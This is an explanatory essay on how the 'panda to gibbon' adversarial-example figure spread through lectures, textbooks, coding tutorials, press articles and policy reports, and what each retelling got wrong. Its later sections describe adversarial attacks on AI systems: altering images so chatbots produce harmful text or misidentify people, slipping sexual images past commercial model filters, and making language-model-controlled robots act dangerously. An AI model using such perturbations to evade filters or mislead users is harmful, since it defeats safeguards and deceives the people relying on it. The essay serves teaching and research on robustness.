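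Neither the text of Goodfellow's Berkeley slides nor that of his Montreal slides from 2015 contains the word "panda". The picture may still have appeared on a slide, such as the Berkeley one headed "Adversarial Examples", but most of the argument relies on other illustrations. Both decks include a series on turning objects into "airplanes", linear models that tell 3s from 7s, and the linear classifier of Karpathy, who had already popularised Goodfellow's panda figure.

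In Montreal, Goodfellow introduced the subject by asking whether neural networks understand their tasks. He compared them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. The comparison implies that a model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons, which is a broader claim than the panda figure illustrates.

The Montreal slides also include a request that researchers test their favourite technique instead of assuming it will fix the problem. The recommended benchmark is the error rate under FGSM at a fixed ε. By 2018 this benchmark looked too easy. In his keynote that year, Goodfellow explained that the first adversarially trained networks resisted the attack used in their training, but that attacks with more computation broke them.

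He wrote notes on nearly every slide of that keynote, and the panda never comes up. To show how models fail, he used his apple in a mesh bag and a stop sign with stickers. He called adding a limited perturbation to a clean picture a "toy game". It is useful because a small enough change doesn't alter the correct label, so researchers can score a model without paying people to label every altered picture. He compared it to the fruit fly, good for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

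He also corrected the misconception, not on the 2015 list, that researchers want perturbations to be imperceptible. He said they would prefer to test models on every possible input if they had a way to label them. The panda figure probably did a lot to spread this misconception, since people remember it for the invisible change.

### Slides made from other slides

Arulraj (2019) states that the slides for *Adversarial Training*, a lecture at Georgia Tech, are based on a lecture by Goodfellow. They follow it almost slide for slide and even keep Goodfellow's use of the first person. Beside three perturbed digits, they repeat his remark on the size of the change word for word, "This is actually small. We typically use 7!"

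In a more serious copying error, Arulraj's deck gives two of Goodfellow's diagrams the same heading, "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting". Goodfellow had headed one of them "Adversarial Examples from Excessive Linearity" and contrasted the two to argue that overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data, is the wrong explanation. A student working from the slides alone would come away with the explanation Goodfellow was arguing against.

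Arulraj also keeps Goodfellow's four-line history, which runs from Dalvi's spam filter in 2004 through Biggio and Szegedy to the "cheap, closed form attack" of 2014. A 2019 University of Washington lecture on another subject, generative adversarial networks, has the same four lines. Their summary of Biggio's 2013 paper is "fool neural nets", although the paper's clearest successes were against linear classifiers.

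Other lecturers borrowed less, and most acknowledged it. Jha, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, thanks Goodfellow and two colleagues for slides. A Hacettepe University lecture lists Goodfellow's talk as one of five sources. Levine credits Goodfellow on several slides and adds a line of his own, "It's not just for gibbons", which also appears in a slide deck from the University of Toronto.

Karpathy's post was a second source, and it explains why lecturers tend to pair the panda with the ostriches of Szegedy and colleagues. The post shows the panda first. Fleck, in *Neural Nets 5*, course notes from the University of Illinois, prints the two in the same order and says that both pictures come from Karpathy's blog. Hand, in *Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, also pairs them, while Louppe starts with the ostriches. The pairing helps if the lecturer explains that Szegedy's team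 aimed at "ostrich", whereas nobody aimed at "gibbon". Louppe's formula for the panda confuses this difference, because it has the target label where the correct one should be but keeps the plus sign. If the loss is the usual error, that step pushes the picture away from the label the attacker wants.

### What changed in the retelling

The confidences mostly survived, apart from rounding. The label on the middle panel often did not.

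| Version | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure, 2014 | panda, 57.7% | nematode, 8.2% | gibbon, 99.3% |
| Goodfellow, 2015 | panda, 60% | no label | gibbon, 99% |
| Patterson | panda, 58% | no label | gibbon, 99% |
| A digest of research papers, 2017 | panda, 59.7% | not shown | gibbon, 99.3% |
| *Convolutional neural networks* | panda, 57.7% | no label | gibbon, 99.3% |
| USC | panda, 58% | nematode, 8% | gibbon, 99% |

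The 59.7% is a harmless misprint, but two misplaced decimal points are more serious. Anyone who used Patterson's misprinted step size of 0.07 would change the picture ten times as much as the original attack did. Goodfellow's Montreal slides give the error of his adversarially trained network on ordinary digits as 0.0782%, while the paper gives 0.782%. On the standard test of 10,000 digits, that means about 8 mistakes instead of 78.

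Someone who sees an unlabelled pattern turn a panda into a gibbon may well suppose that the pattern contains a hidden gibbon. The original label, a low-confidence "nematode", is evidence against this, so readers lose a clue when it is left out. Goodfellow himself was one of the first to drop it, replacing it in 2015 with the words "Tiny adversarial perturbation".

Descriptions of the pattern vary. Fleck writes of patterns "fairly close to random noise" that push the network towards or away from a label. They do push the network this way, but comparing them to random noise is misleading, because truly random changes of the same size have almost no effect. Levine, by contrast, writes on his slide that "this is not random noise".

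Some lecturers changed the attack. O'Reilly shows a series of perturbations that all leave the label at "panda" until a final one produces "gibbon". A companion deck from the same Interactive Audio Lab credits the 2014 paper with a formula that repeats the step, then shows the original figure under the words "Yes, it's just that easy". Repeating the step is a real and stronger method, but the panda image was made with only one. Glickman and Protopapas's Harvard lecture, *Adversarial Neural Networks*, uses "panda", "gibbon" and "ostrich" as sample answers from a model that the attacker can only query. Both famous pictures came from white-box attacks, so the lecture is using the animals as stock labels for any attack. A 2021 University of Washington lecture correctly describes the original aim as "anything but Panda".

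The example sometimes changed outside the classroom. In a 2017 post on the forum MetaFilter, *No This Isn't About Knitting*, the panda turns into a pickup truck instead of a gibbon.

The picture also came to stand for a harmless attack. In the description of a panel discussion, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, the panda is the example of a harmless mistake and a stop sign with stickers is the example of a dangerous one. In a slide on public perception, O'Reilly contrasts "haha that's not a gibbon it's a panda" with boasts of crashing self-driving cars, then says that people often exaggerate the danger.

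### How often people reused it

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the figure has been reproduced. The cases above show that it spread to a radiology journal, a course on audio, and an introductory engineering class, where *Adversarial Approaches are Even More Stark* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022) presents the altered panda as "this … gibbon". These cases don't show what share of lecturers used the figure. Courses that post their slides online may not be typical, and many lecturers copied from Goodfellow or Karpathy, so the number of slide decks with the panda overstates how many lecturers chose it independently.

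Some lecturers used other animals. Haim (2021), in *Adversarial Examples and Robustness*, keeps the panda image's layout as a sum, but starts with a pig classified with 98.6% confidence, adds 0.02 times a pattern, and ends with an image classified as an airliner with 99.0% confidence. Dohyun Kim also began with a pig labelled "airliner", even when presenting the panda paper to a research group at the Korean university KAIST.

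## Textbooks and programming tutorials

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) reprinted the panda figure in their textbook *Deep Learning*, with all three labels and confidence scores. They placed it in the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, which covers ways to help a network do well on data it has not seen. They mention computer security in one sentence, as "beyond the scope of this chapter".

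### The panda as a lesson in regularization

The textbook's discussion begins with whether networks that match people on standard tests understand those tasks as people do. One way to find out is to search for examples that a network gets wrong. The textbook cites Szegedy and colleagues, whose search succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and then gives the panda as an example. But the panda came from the one-step method, which involves no search, so that success rate does not apply to it.

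They name excessive linearity as one of the main causes, as Goodfellow and colleagues had in the panda paper. Their remedy is adversarial training, which they say makes a network "locally constant", meaning that its output hardly changes near a training picture. A purely linear model cannot learn this because its slope is the same everywhere. Making it flat around one picture would make it flat around all of them, and it could no longer tell a panda from a gibbon. But a neural network can be flat near the training pictures and steep between them.

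The same idea helps with pictures that nobody has labelled. Suppose a trained network labels one "panda". The developer looks for a small change that alters the label, then trains the network to give both versions the same label. This works without anyone checking the picture, provided that the network is usually right and small changes do not turn one kind of object into another.

The textbook *Deep Learning* uses the panda to show how to improve a network. It also states that adversarial training can reduce errors on ordinary test data, a claim that co-author Ian Goodfellow had qualified by 2018. The finished book receives only small corrections, so students still read the 2016 account.

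### Chollet's "gibbon" gradient

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, used the panda to make a point about perception in *The limitations of deep learning*, a July 2017 Keras Blog post adapted from his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He explains that adding a "gibbon" gradient to a picture of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, which is a different attack from the one in the figure.

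| Step | Chollet's description | The panda figure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | "Gibbon", the answer the attacker wants | "Panda", the correct answer |
| Compute a gradient | How each pixel value affects the score for "gibbon" | How each pixel value affects the error on "panda" |
| Change the picture | Raise the score for "gibbon" | Raise the error on "panda" |
| Check the result | Only "gibbon" counts as success | Any wrong label counts as success |

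Chollet's attack is targeted because the attacker chooses "gibbon" before altering the picture. In the original, "gibbon" is the label GoogLeNet output for the altered picture. The attack would also have succeeded if GoogLeNet had labeled it "weasel", as it did when Julia Evans tried the one-step method on her own picture of a panda.

The panda figure is not evidence that Goodfellow's team chose the gibbon, or that an equally faint pattern could have given them "school bus", though a reader of Chollet's post would reasonably conclude both. Attackers can sometimes choose the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did with the ostriches, but that took a long search for each image.

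The same misreading still appeared nine years later. TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) says that attackers can use gradients to push a model "toward a target misclassification", and that the panda example was made this way. It also wrongly describes the method as finding the smallest change with the largest effect. Goodfellow's team fixed the size of the change in advance and moved every value by that amount. An online course from Test Automation University describes the aim correctly, saying that the attack "just wanted it to guess wrong".

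Chollet uses the panda as evidence of "the brittleness of these models" and of a "deep difference" between what they compute and human perception. He also uses it to warn against anthropomorphizing them, comparing people who assume that a captioning model understands pictures to people who draw a smiley face on a rock and start to see the rock as happy. In his view, a network only learns to map training inputs to training labels and lacks the bodily experience on which human understanding rests. He calls the result "local generalization", which soon fails on inputs unlike the training data.

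The panda example supports the first part of this well, since a change that people cannot see changes the network's answer. It is irrelevant to whether understanding requires a body. It also does not show that networks fail whenever an input differs slightly from their training data, because random changes of the same size have almost no effect. Chollet's wider forecasts in the post also call for caution. He wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working code, but such models now do this routinely.

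### From one panda to 10,000 digits

Programming tutorials tend to show the panda and then attack something else. PyImageSearch's *Adversarial images and attacks with Keras and TensorFlow* (2020) introduces it as "the classic example" before attacking a ResNet, a later type of image classifier. Weights & Biases' *An Introduction to Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* omits the panda and starts with an image of a pig.

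*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, calls the panda example "famous" and uses it to explain the symbols in the FGSM formula. Inkawhich correctly states that the attacker wants a wrong answer and does not care which one. The tutorial then switches to a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

The learner runs FGSM on the 10,000 test digits at seven strengths. At each strength, the program counts the digits the network still labels correctly. Digits the network got wrong before the attack count as errors.

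| ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% |
| .05 | 96.05% |
| .1 | 87.43% |
| .15 | 71.08% |
| .2 | 48.59% |
| .25 | 27.18% |
| .3 | 14.11% |

The panda figure shows one photograph at one ε, while the curve shows how much change a typical digit can withstand and where the network starts to fail. The curve also lets readers compare networks. Two networks might both fail almost completely at an ε of .3, while one gets 95% of the digits right at .1 and the other only 50%. A pair of successful attack images would not show that difference. However, the curve covers only one attack, and a stronger one could lower the accuracy further at the same ε.

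The changes are also easier to see in Inkawhich's results than in the panda image. He writes that they start to become evident at ε = .15. At .1, the network still gets 87% of the digits right, so most of the drop in accuracy comes after a person can see that something is wrong. This is partly because grey specks stand out on the digits' plain black background. Running the code shows a learner that FGSM works, but not that a mostly invisible attack can defeat the network.

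Inkawhich writes that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing between .25 and .3, but the last printed accuracy is 14.11%, and guessing among ten digits would give 10%. The text probably describes an earlier run.

MindSpore's *FGSM Network Adversarial Attack*, a tutorial for another programming library, also goes from the panda to handwritten digits, but tests only one attack strength. Accuracy falls from 98.8% to 41.1% at an ε of .5. MindSpore's code first stretches the pixel values over a range about 3.2 times as wide as Inkawhich's, so its .5 corresponds to roughly .15 on his scale. At that strength, his network still got 71% right; its accuracy fell to 14% at .3.

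### Attacking 5,000 photographs

*Tutorial 10* of the University of Amsterdam's UvA DL Notebooks stays closer to the original. It shows the panda, then lets learners attack ResNet34, a network trained on ImageNet, using five photographs for each of the 1,000 labels. The default ε is .02 on rescaled pixel values, or about one brightness level out of 255, which is close to the panda's.

The network mislabels 19.10% of the photographs before the attack and 93.56% after it, so about 92% of the photographs it had labelled correctly now have a wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues measured only 63% to 69% on another network, even with larger changes, so the method's success depends heavily on which network it attacks.

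The learner can also check how strange the wrong labels are. In the notebook's examples, the network mistakes a tench for another kind of fish and a great white shark for a dugong. These few pictures are all of fish because the program loads them in order, so they are weak evidence about other categories. Across all 5,000 photographs, the correct label is still among the network's top five guesses about 40% of the time. The attack often moves the correct label down the list but leaves it near the top, which readers would not expect from a single picture labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

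In the second half of the notebook, learners do choose the wrong label. They train a small square patch that makes the network classify a photograph as, for example, "toaster" or "pineapple", wherever the program pastes it. Patches covering 2% of the picture succeed 43% to 80% of the time, depending on the label, and those covering 8% succeed 96% to 99% of the time. Chollet's readers might attribute this kind of control to the panda example, but here the change to the picture is easy to see.

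The learner can then try a patch on a network that it was not made for. The large pineapple patch fools ResNet34 98.72% of the time and DenseNet121, which has a different design, 65.28% of the time. The panda figure involves only one network, so it doesn't show whether an attack made for one network works on another.

### Guides with adjustable attacks

For *Panda or not Panda*, You, Tse and Zhao (2023) interviewed three learners and three teachers about what makes adversarial examples hard to understand. One teacher said that comparing two images does not explain why the model gets one of them wrong. Another wanted students to see the effect on a whole collection of images as well as on individual ones.

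The researchers objected to existing teaching tools. Showing the original beside the altered picture achieves little when the two look identical. Handwritten digits make the changes visible, which they warn could give learners "a false sense of security" about spotting an attack. They were criticising an earlier web tool, but the same objection applies to the PyTorch and MindSpore tutorials.

Their own program, AdvEx, lets a learner set ε to 0, .01, .02 or .03 and watch the accuracy of two networks change. A scatterplot places pictures that a network treats as similar close together, and the dots move and change colour as the attack takes effect. Clicking on a dot shows the picture, the perturbation and the confidence in every label before and after the attack. A learner can find the strength at which a particular picture gets a new label and see which labels gained confidence. The panda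 figure gives only the top label and its confidence for each image.

You et al. chose FGSM partly because of its well-known panda image, and the teachers they consulted recommended it as the usual introductory attack. Their demonstration uses pictures from CIFAR-10, which has no category for pandas or gibbons. They also credit the panda image with "the birth of adversarial machine learning (AML) research", although researchers had already been studying attacks on spam filters for a decade.

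You and Zhao (2024) followed this with *Panda or Gibbon*, an interactive guide for beginners that runs FGSM against two ResNet-34 networks, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Learners can compare clean and altered pictures on both networks to test how much of the weakness comes from the way a network was trained. The panda figure doesn't allow this comparison because it shows only an undefended network.

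Teaching materials differ in how they assess adversarial training. You and colleagues call it the most effective defence, while the Amsterdam notebook warns that training on FGSM examples usually just moves the network from one weak spot to another. These views are compatible because AdvEx uses a network trained with a later and stronger method than FGSM training. A third guide, *A Visual Tour to Empirical Neural Network Robustness* (2024), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, lets readers explore the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and resistance to attack. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps while keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

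### Reprints and newer editions

The figure also reached students of other subjects. *Convolutional neural networks*, a 2018 review for radiologists, reprints it with permission and gives both confidence scores in the caption. The caption does not name GoogLeNet or mention that the attack required access to the network's parameters. The figure is evidence only about changes calculated for a particular network, but radiologists are used to noise as the grain in a scan, so some might take it as a warning that a slightly grainy scan could fool a network.

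PyTorch's tutorial, last updated in January 2025, still introduces the attack with the panda image, and TDWI used the image in May 2026.

Chollet's book has changed more. The third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (Manning, 2025) is "a comprehensive overhaul", according to the book's website. An earlier Manning edition opened its section on the limitations of deep learning with the risk of anthropomorphizing, which the panda had illustrated in 2017. The new edition's chapter *The future of AI* starts instead with models' difficulty adapting to anything new. In the matching chapter of a sister book, Manning's *The future of AI*, anthropomorphizing drops to fourth, behind a heading on how sensitive models are "to phrasing and other distractors". The panda may survive as a secondary example, but judging by that heading, Chollet now looks for brittleness mainly in how language models respond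 to the wording of a question.

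## Press articles, public explainers and policy reports

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, published on 24 February 2017 by Goodfellow and five co-authors, opens with the panda. They called adversarial examples "optical illusions for machines", a comparison journalists were still using eight years later.

### From the panda to a stop sign

The OpenAI post moves from the panda to road traffic in three short paragraphs. It first uses the panda to show what an adversarial example looks like. The second example is a picture of a washer that researchers printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a smartphone, which a classifier labelled a "safe". The post then suggests that an attacker could use stickers or paint to make an autonomous vehicle read a stop sign as a "yield" sign.

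The words "The approach is quite robust" link the panda to the printed picture of a washer, but the evidence for robustness comes from the washer. According to Goodfellow in 2015, the change to the panda was too faint to alter an ordinary image file, so it would be unlikely to survive being printed and photographed with a phone.

The post also describes the panda's perturbation as "calculated to make the image be recognized as a gibbon", which sounds like a targeted attack. Chollet made the same mistake five months later, but unlike him, one of the post's authors had helped make the image.

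OpenAI's interest in adversarial examples came from AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. OpenAI writes that people usually associate the field with the distant problem of controlling learning agents far more intelligent than humans. Adversarial examples gave researchers a concrete short-term problem that was hard enough to require serious effort. They also showed that even simple algorithms already behave in ways nobody intended.

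The panda is good evidence for that last claim. GoogLeNet's designers wanted it to label anything that looks like a panda "panda", but it labeled the altered picture "gibbon". The panda is much weaker evidence that fixing such errors would help control a highly intelligent agent, because a classifier labels pictures and does not pursue goals. The post partly addresses this weakness with experiments on game-playing agents. In one, a change too subtle for people to notice made an agent move its Pong paddle down when it should have moved up.

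The piece also explains why an obvious defence fails. If a company hides its model's confidence scores and returns only the top label, a tiny change to a picture will usually leave the answer the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. But every picture that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacker can find such pictures by training a substitute model on the original's answers and attacking the substitute, since pictures that fool the substitute often fool the original too.

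*When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a digest of research papers, appeared four days after OpenAI's post. It printed the panda at the start of its summary of a paper on black-box attacks, just after a warning about driverless cars. The panda was the wrong picture for that paper because it came from a white-box attack.

### The panda in the press

Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* had already shown the panda in 2016. According to the caption, which does not give the confidence scores, Google researchers made networks classify it as a gibbon "by applying light distortion". The article opens with Clever Hans, the horse that Goodfellow had used in his Montreal lecture. The panda is one of several examples it gives of machines that have learned to give correct answers without understanding them.

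The magazine then turns to driverless cars and gives more evidence than most accounts do. It describes an experiment in which researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Google and the US Army Research Laboratory attacked a network hosted by MetaMind, an online service, and fooled it up to 84.24% of the time. They had trained the network themselves, but their attack did not rely on knowledge of its internals. The article also shows road signs that the researchers altered so that a network misread them.

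Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, told the magazine that she doubted both ways of using such an attack on a car. Someone who can tamper with the camera's feed doesn't need a subtle perturbation, because they can send the car any picture. Someone who paints the perturbation on a real sign needs the camera to pick it up, and she doubted that the low-resolution cameras in driverless cars could.

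The article is less reliable on defences. It reports that Goodfellow trained networks on altered images while "specifying that they were fake", and that this made the attack over 90% less effective. In the panda paper, each altered digit kept its correct label, and the error rate fell by 80%.

Ben Dickson opens his July 2020 article in The Next Web, *What is adversarial machine learning?*, with the two pandas and remarks that, "oddly enough", GoogLeNet was more confident about the gibbon than about the panda. He then describes the field's results as ranging from "funny, benign, and embarrassing", such as a network taking a turtle for a rifle, to potentially harmful, such as a self-driving car taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

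Dickson describes making adversarial examples as "a trial-and-error process" of adjusting pixels and checking the confidences. Some black-box attacks work this way, but the panda image required only one gradient computation and one step. His sample output gives panda 90%, gibbon 50% and black bear 15%, which adds up to 155% instead of 100%.

### What an attack on a car would require

Labelling a panda "gibbon" harms nobody, so writers who want to explain why adversarial examples matter tend to move on to attacks on vehicles. This is reasonable as a warning, because cars also use neural networks to recognise what is in front of them, but an attack on a car has to meet several conditions that the attack on the panda image did not.

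An attack on a car's vision system has to work through a camera. Goodfellow and colleagues fed the altered values straight into GoogLeNet, whereas a car's camera captures a sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), an early version of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues, states in its panda caption that the attack has only limited ability to survive geometric changes to the image. Other attacks are more robust. Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* reports that researchers made an algorithm misidentify up to 97% of images photographed with an ordinary smartphone. This is strong evidence that some perturbations survive a camera, although photographing a sheet of paper with a phone is an easier test than capturing a sign from a moving car.

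An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign also controls less of the picture. The pattern added to the panda photo covers the whole image, including the background, but this attacker cannot change the sky and trees behind the sign.

The panda attack needed GoogLeNet's parameters, but a car maker may keep its own model's parameters secret. The relevant example in that case is the MetaMind experiment, which attacked a model without access to its parameters.

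The harm an adversarial example can do also depends on which wrong label the model gives. Nobody chose "gibbon" for the panda picture, and any other wrong label would have illustrated the problem equally well. But a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may still slow down, while one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign may drive straight through, so an attacker who wants to cause a crash needs some control over the label.

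Finally, the car has to act on the mistake. If it also uses a map that marks the stop sign, for example, it might stop anyway. Bishop similarly told Popular Science that how realistic an attack is depends on what kind of system the car has.

### "A few carefully chosen pixels"

In June 2019, the Netherlands eScience Center, a Dutch research institute, used the panda in *Why adversarial examples are not scary…but are most likely useful*, which argues that adversarial examples help researchers understand the limits they expose in neural networks. The author doubts that they are a security threat, because an attacker usually has easier methods. For instance, an attacker could unlock someone's phone by showing its face recognition a photograph of the owner.

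The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda, changes practically every pixel, but the author explains the image as the result of changing "a few carefully chosen pixels". TDWI makes the same mistake when it lists "A few pixels changed by an amount too small to see" among the ways to fool a model, as does Popular Science when it explains such attacks as changes to "a small minority" of points. Some other attacks do alter only a few pixels.

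No value in the altered panda moved by more than .007, so there are no bad pixels for software to find and repair. Someone who thinks a few bad pixels cause the error might expect such a repair to work, and the author encourages this idea by blaming "weird pixels" that were missing from the training pictures. This explanation also omits the main point of the 2014 paper, that a very large number of tiny changes can add up to a big one.

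The author also replaces the gibbon in the explanation, describing a network that tells pandas from cats, and admits to choosing cats because they are cuter. With only two labels, any mistake about a panda has to be "cat", so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same result. GoogLeNet had about a thousand labels, but readers of the Dutch version have no reason to wonder why it classified the panda as a "gibbon".

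The author also attributes the panda's popularity in data science to its cuteness, joking in brackets that "Pandas are so cute, therefore they are used" a lot. The author gives no evidence for this, but it may be partly right. A panda is also easy to recognise in a thumbnail, so even a reader who only glances at it can tell that "gibbon" is wrong.

### Comiter's grid of attacks

Comiter (2019) uses the panda as a thumbnail in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2019 report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre for international security. He begins with a terrorist who needs only a few pieces of tape to make a self-driving car see a stop sign as a green light, though in the experiment he cites, the stop sign was mistaken for a speed limit sign. He cites the panda paper for a different danger, "digital dust" that people cannot see on an image.

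Comiter calls all such attacks "input attacks", to distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a model during training. He sorts input attacks by whether the target is a physical object or a digital file, and by whether people can see the change.

| | Physical object | Digital file |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see the change** | A stop sign with tape on it | A celebrity's photograph with glasses drawn on |
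| **People cannot see the change** | A 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels "rifle" | The panda |

The panda image represents one of four types of attack in the grid, and Comiter explains when an attacker would choose each type. Shown alone, the image can give the impression that every attack is digital and invisible.

Invisible changes suit someone who controls the whole image file. Comiter gives the example of a user who wants to post an illegal image on a social network and alters it so that the automatic filter lets it through, while people still see the same picture. This is closer to the panda example than an altered stop sign is, because the altered values can reach the filter without passing through a camera. The user would still need a perturbation that works after the image is saved and uploaded.

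Physical attacks may need larger, coarser patterns, since a camera can destroy fine detail. People can still overlook these patterns because they are used to ignoring graffiti and worn signs. A large pattern may even work better than a small one if it looks like it belongs there, such as a logo on a T-shirt.

The turtle shows that a physical attack can also be hard to see. Its makers blended the pattern into the markings on its shell and flippers, and the classifier misidentified the turtle from different angles. Dickson treats it as a funny mistake, while Comiter asks what would happen if somebody used the same technique on a 3D-printed gun.

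The grid leaves out how much the attacker knows, which Comiter covers separately. His cases range from an attacker who has the model, as Goodfellow's team did, to an attacker who can only keep uploading altered images until one gets past the filter.

Comiter wrongly gives GoogLeNet's answer for the altered panda image as "monkey", though gibbons are apes. He also writes in one chapter that "subtle changes to a handful of pixels" are enough to defeat an AI system, but in a later one he correctly describes small changes to the entire image.

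He proposes "AI Security Compliance" programmes, in which organisations would assess the risk of attack before adopting an AI system, make attacks harder to carry out, and plan their response to a successful one. He wants regulators to require these programmes for government systems and high-risk private ones, and to leave them optional elsewhere. The panda image supports the premise that a model can work well on ordinary inputs and still fail under attack. Regulators deciding which systems count as high-risk would also need evidence of how often attacks succeed against real products and how much harm they cause, which a single image cannot provide.

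### The panda in 2025 and 2026

Journalists still introduce adversarial examples with the panda. Sandrine Ceurstemont's 2025 article *When Images Fool AI Models*, published in the magazine of a large computing society, Communications of the ACM, begins by naming the panda and the stop sign as "well-known cases". The article later describes an experiment in which researchers altered the panda photograph to make chatbots produce harmful text.

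Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ceurstemont that there had been no significant breakthrough in defences for five years. He and his colleagues had also attacked robots and self-driving cars controlled by language models, and easily made them behave dangerously. He considered the complete system much more vulnerable than the model alone. This is evidence against the hope that the rest of a car would catch the model's mistakes, at least in cars controlled by language models.

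In February 2026, the University of Iowa (2026) illustrated a news item with a different panda picture, to which its researchers had added noise. An AI model labelled the picture "bubble". The university makes a weaker claim about this image than Goodfellow and colleagues made about theirs. It says people can still easily recognise the panda, but they may well notice the noise.

The Iowa panda accompanies a mathematical explanation of why networks are so easy to fool. Ziqing Lu, one of the lead authors, says that a trained network compresses its input and in effect looks at only a small subset of the meaningful features. If pandas and gibbons differed in a hundred ways, an attacker could fool a classifier that relies on five of them by disguising just those five, but would have to disguise many to fool a classifier that weighs them all. The team's analysis shows that a network can be far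 less robust than an ideal classifier, and that more inputs can make this worse. Goodfellow and colleagues also blamed the number of inputs, but their reason was that many small changes add up.

TDWI's May 2026 article gives the panda a larger role in history, concluding that "That discovery opened a field," which overlooks earlier work on spam filters. It also dates the image to 2013, a year too early. The article says the classifier recognised the original panda "with high confidence", but the figure was 57.7%. Because the article omits that number, readers cannot tell that the network was already unsure about the photograph before it was altered.

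Specialists have begun to treat the panda as an example whose relevance needs defending. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues name the panda and a cat labelled "guacamole" as the standard demonstrations, and concede that critics have reasonably asked "so what?" They answer that people now ask chatbots to check facts in images and to compare products. A user who asks a chatbot about an altered photograph gets a fluent answer about something else and may believe it, whereas the mistake is obvious when a panda is labelled "gibbon".

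In one of their examples, the user sees an image of a headline announcing that a famous billionaire has died. The attacker has altered the image so that the chatbot interprets it as a portrait of a particular billionaire. When the user asks "who is it?", the chatbot gives that person's name. The answer doesn't say that anyone has died, but next to the headline it seems to confirm a false rumour.

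For this to work, the attacker has to choose what the chatbot recognizes in an image, without access to its parameters. Zhang and colleagues made their images on publicly available models, using projected gradient descent, a multi-step variant of the method used for the panda image, and relied on the images also fooling commercial models. They tried to make six commercial models misidentify people or let sexual images past filters. Across hundreds of tests, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

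## Why the answer was "gibbon", and whether other networks agree

GoogLeNet divides 100% of its probability among about 1,000 fixed labels, none of which means "altered panda" or "don't know". When the attack reduced the probability of "panda", the lost share had to go to other labels, and almost all of it went to "gibbon".

### What the 99.3% measures

The figure doesn't give the confidence in "gibbon" before the attack, which was at most 42.3% but may have been much lower. Log-odds measure how far the network's confidence moved in each case. A label's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are its share divided by the combined share of all other labels. At 99.3%, the log-odds for "gibbon" are ln(99.3/0.7), or 4.95.

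| "Gibbon" before the attack | Log-odds before | Rise to 4.95 | Average effect needed per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.3%, the most possible | −0.31 | 5.3 | .005 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 9.5 | .009 |
| 0.04%, an equal split of the 42.3% | −7.77 | 12.7 | .012 |

The last column assumes that the network responds in proportion to small changes. The attack moved 150,528 values by .007 each, for a total of about 1,054. For the log-odds to rise by 5.3, moving a single value by 1 must raise them by an average of 5.3/1,054, or about .005. The average effect needed is small even for the largest rise in the table.

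The softmax calculates the 99.3% confidence from the scores for one picture, without using any record of how often such scores have been wrong. People often read the figure as a 0.7% chance of error, which would be right if the network were calibrated. Of all the pictures that a calibrated network labels with 90% confidence, 90% have the right label. Checking calibration takes a large collection of labelled pictures, and the result applies only to pictures of that kind.

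Calibration can fail badly under attack. In the digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a maxout network classified only 10.6% of the altered digits correctly, but its average confidence over all of them was at least 87%.

Ben Dickson found it odd that GoogLeNet could be more confident about the gibbon than about the panda. This was possible because the attack moved every pixel value in the direction that counted against "panda", whereas in an ordinary photograph some values happen to favour the top label and others count against it.

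An extra label for "none of these" would be of limited help. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their networks 10,000 images of random noise and counted any confidence above 50% in a digit as an error. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images. When they replaced its softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten, the error rate was still 68%. Training on noise reduced it to zero, but noise altered with one FGSM step still fooled the network. The altered photograph also still shows a panda, so "none of these" would be the wrong answer for it.

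### Why another mammal

Nobody aimed at "gibbon", but the FGSM formula makes some wrong labels likelier than others. For a network that ends in a softmax, the gradient of the error on "panda" can be written as

∇ₓJ = Σₖ pₖ (∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_panda)

The sum runs over every label k except "panda". Here zₖ is the score for label k, and pₖ is its confidence before the attack. Each bracket is the direction that raises label k's score relative to the score for "panda", and pₖ weights that direction. If "gibbon" started at 10% and "school bus" at 0.01%, the direction towards "gibbon" would get 1,000 times as much weight. The attack therefore tends to promote labels that already had relatively high confidence, which for a photograph of a panda are probably other animals. But a label with low initial confidence can still gain a lot if its score is very sensitive to the pixels.

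In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues measured which wrong labels adversarial images get. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, attacked them with two multi-step methods, and collected 289,244 cases in which an image made on one network fooled another. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label had been among the fooled network's top five guesses for the original photograph.

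They also checked how often the wrong label belonged to the same group of animals as the right one. The last column below shows how often this would happen if the wrong label were picked at random from the other 999.

| Original photograph | Labels in the group | Wrong label in the same group | If picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 218 | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Dog or other canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
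| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
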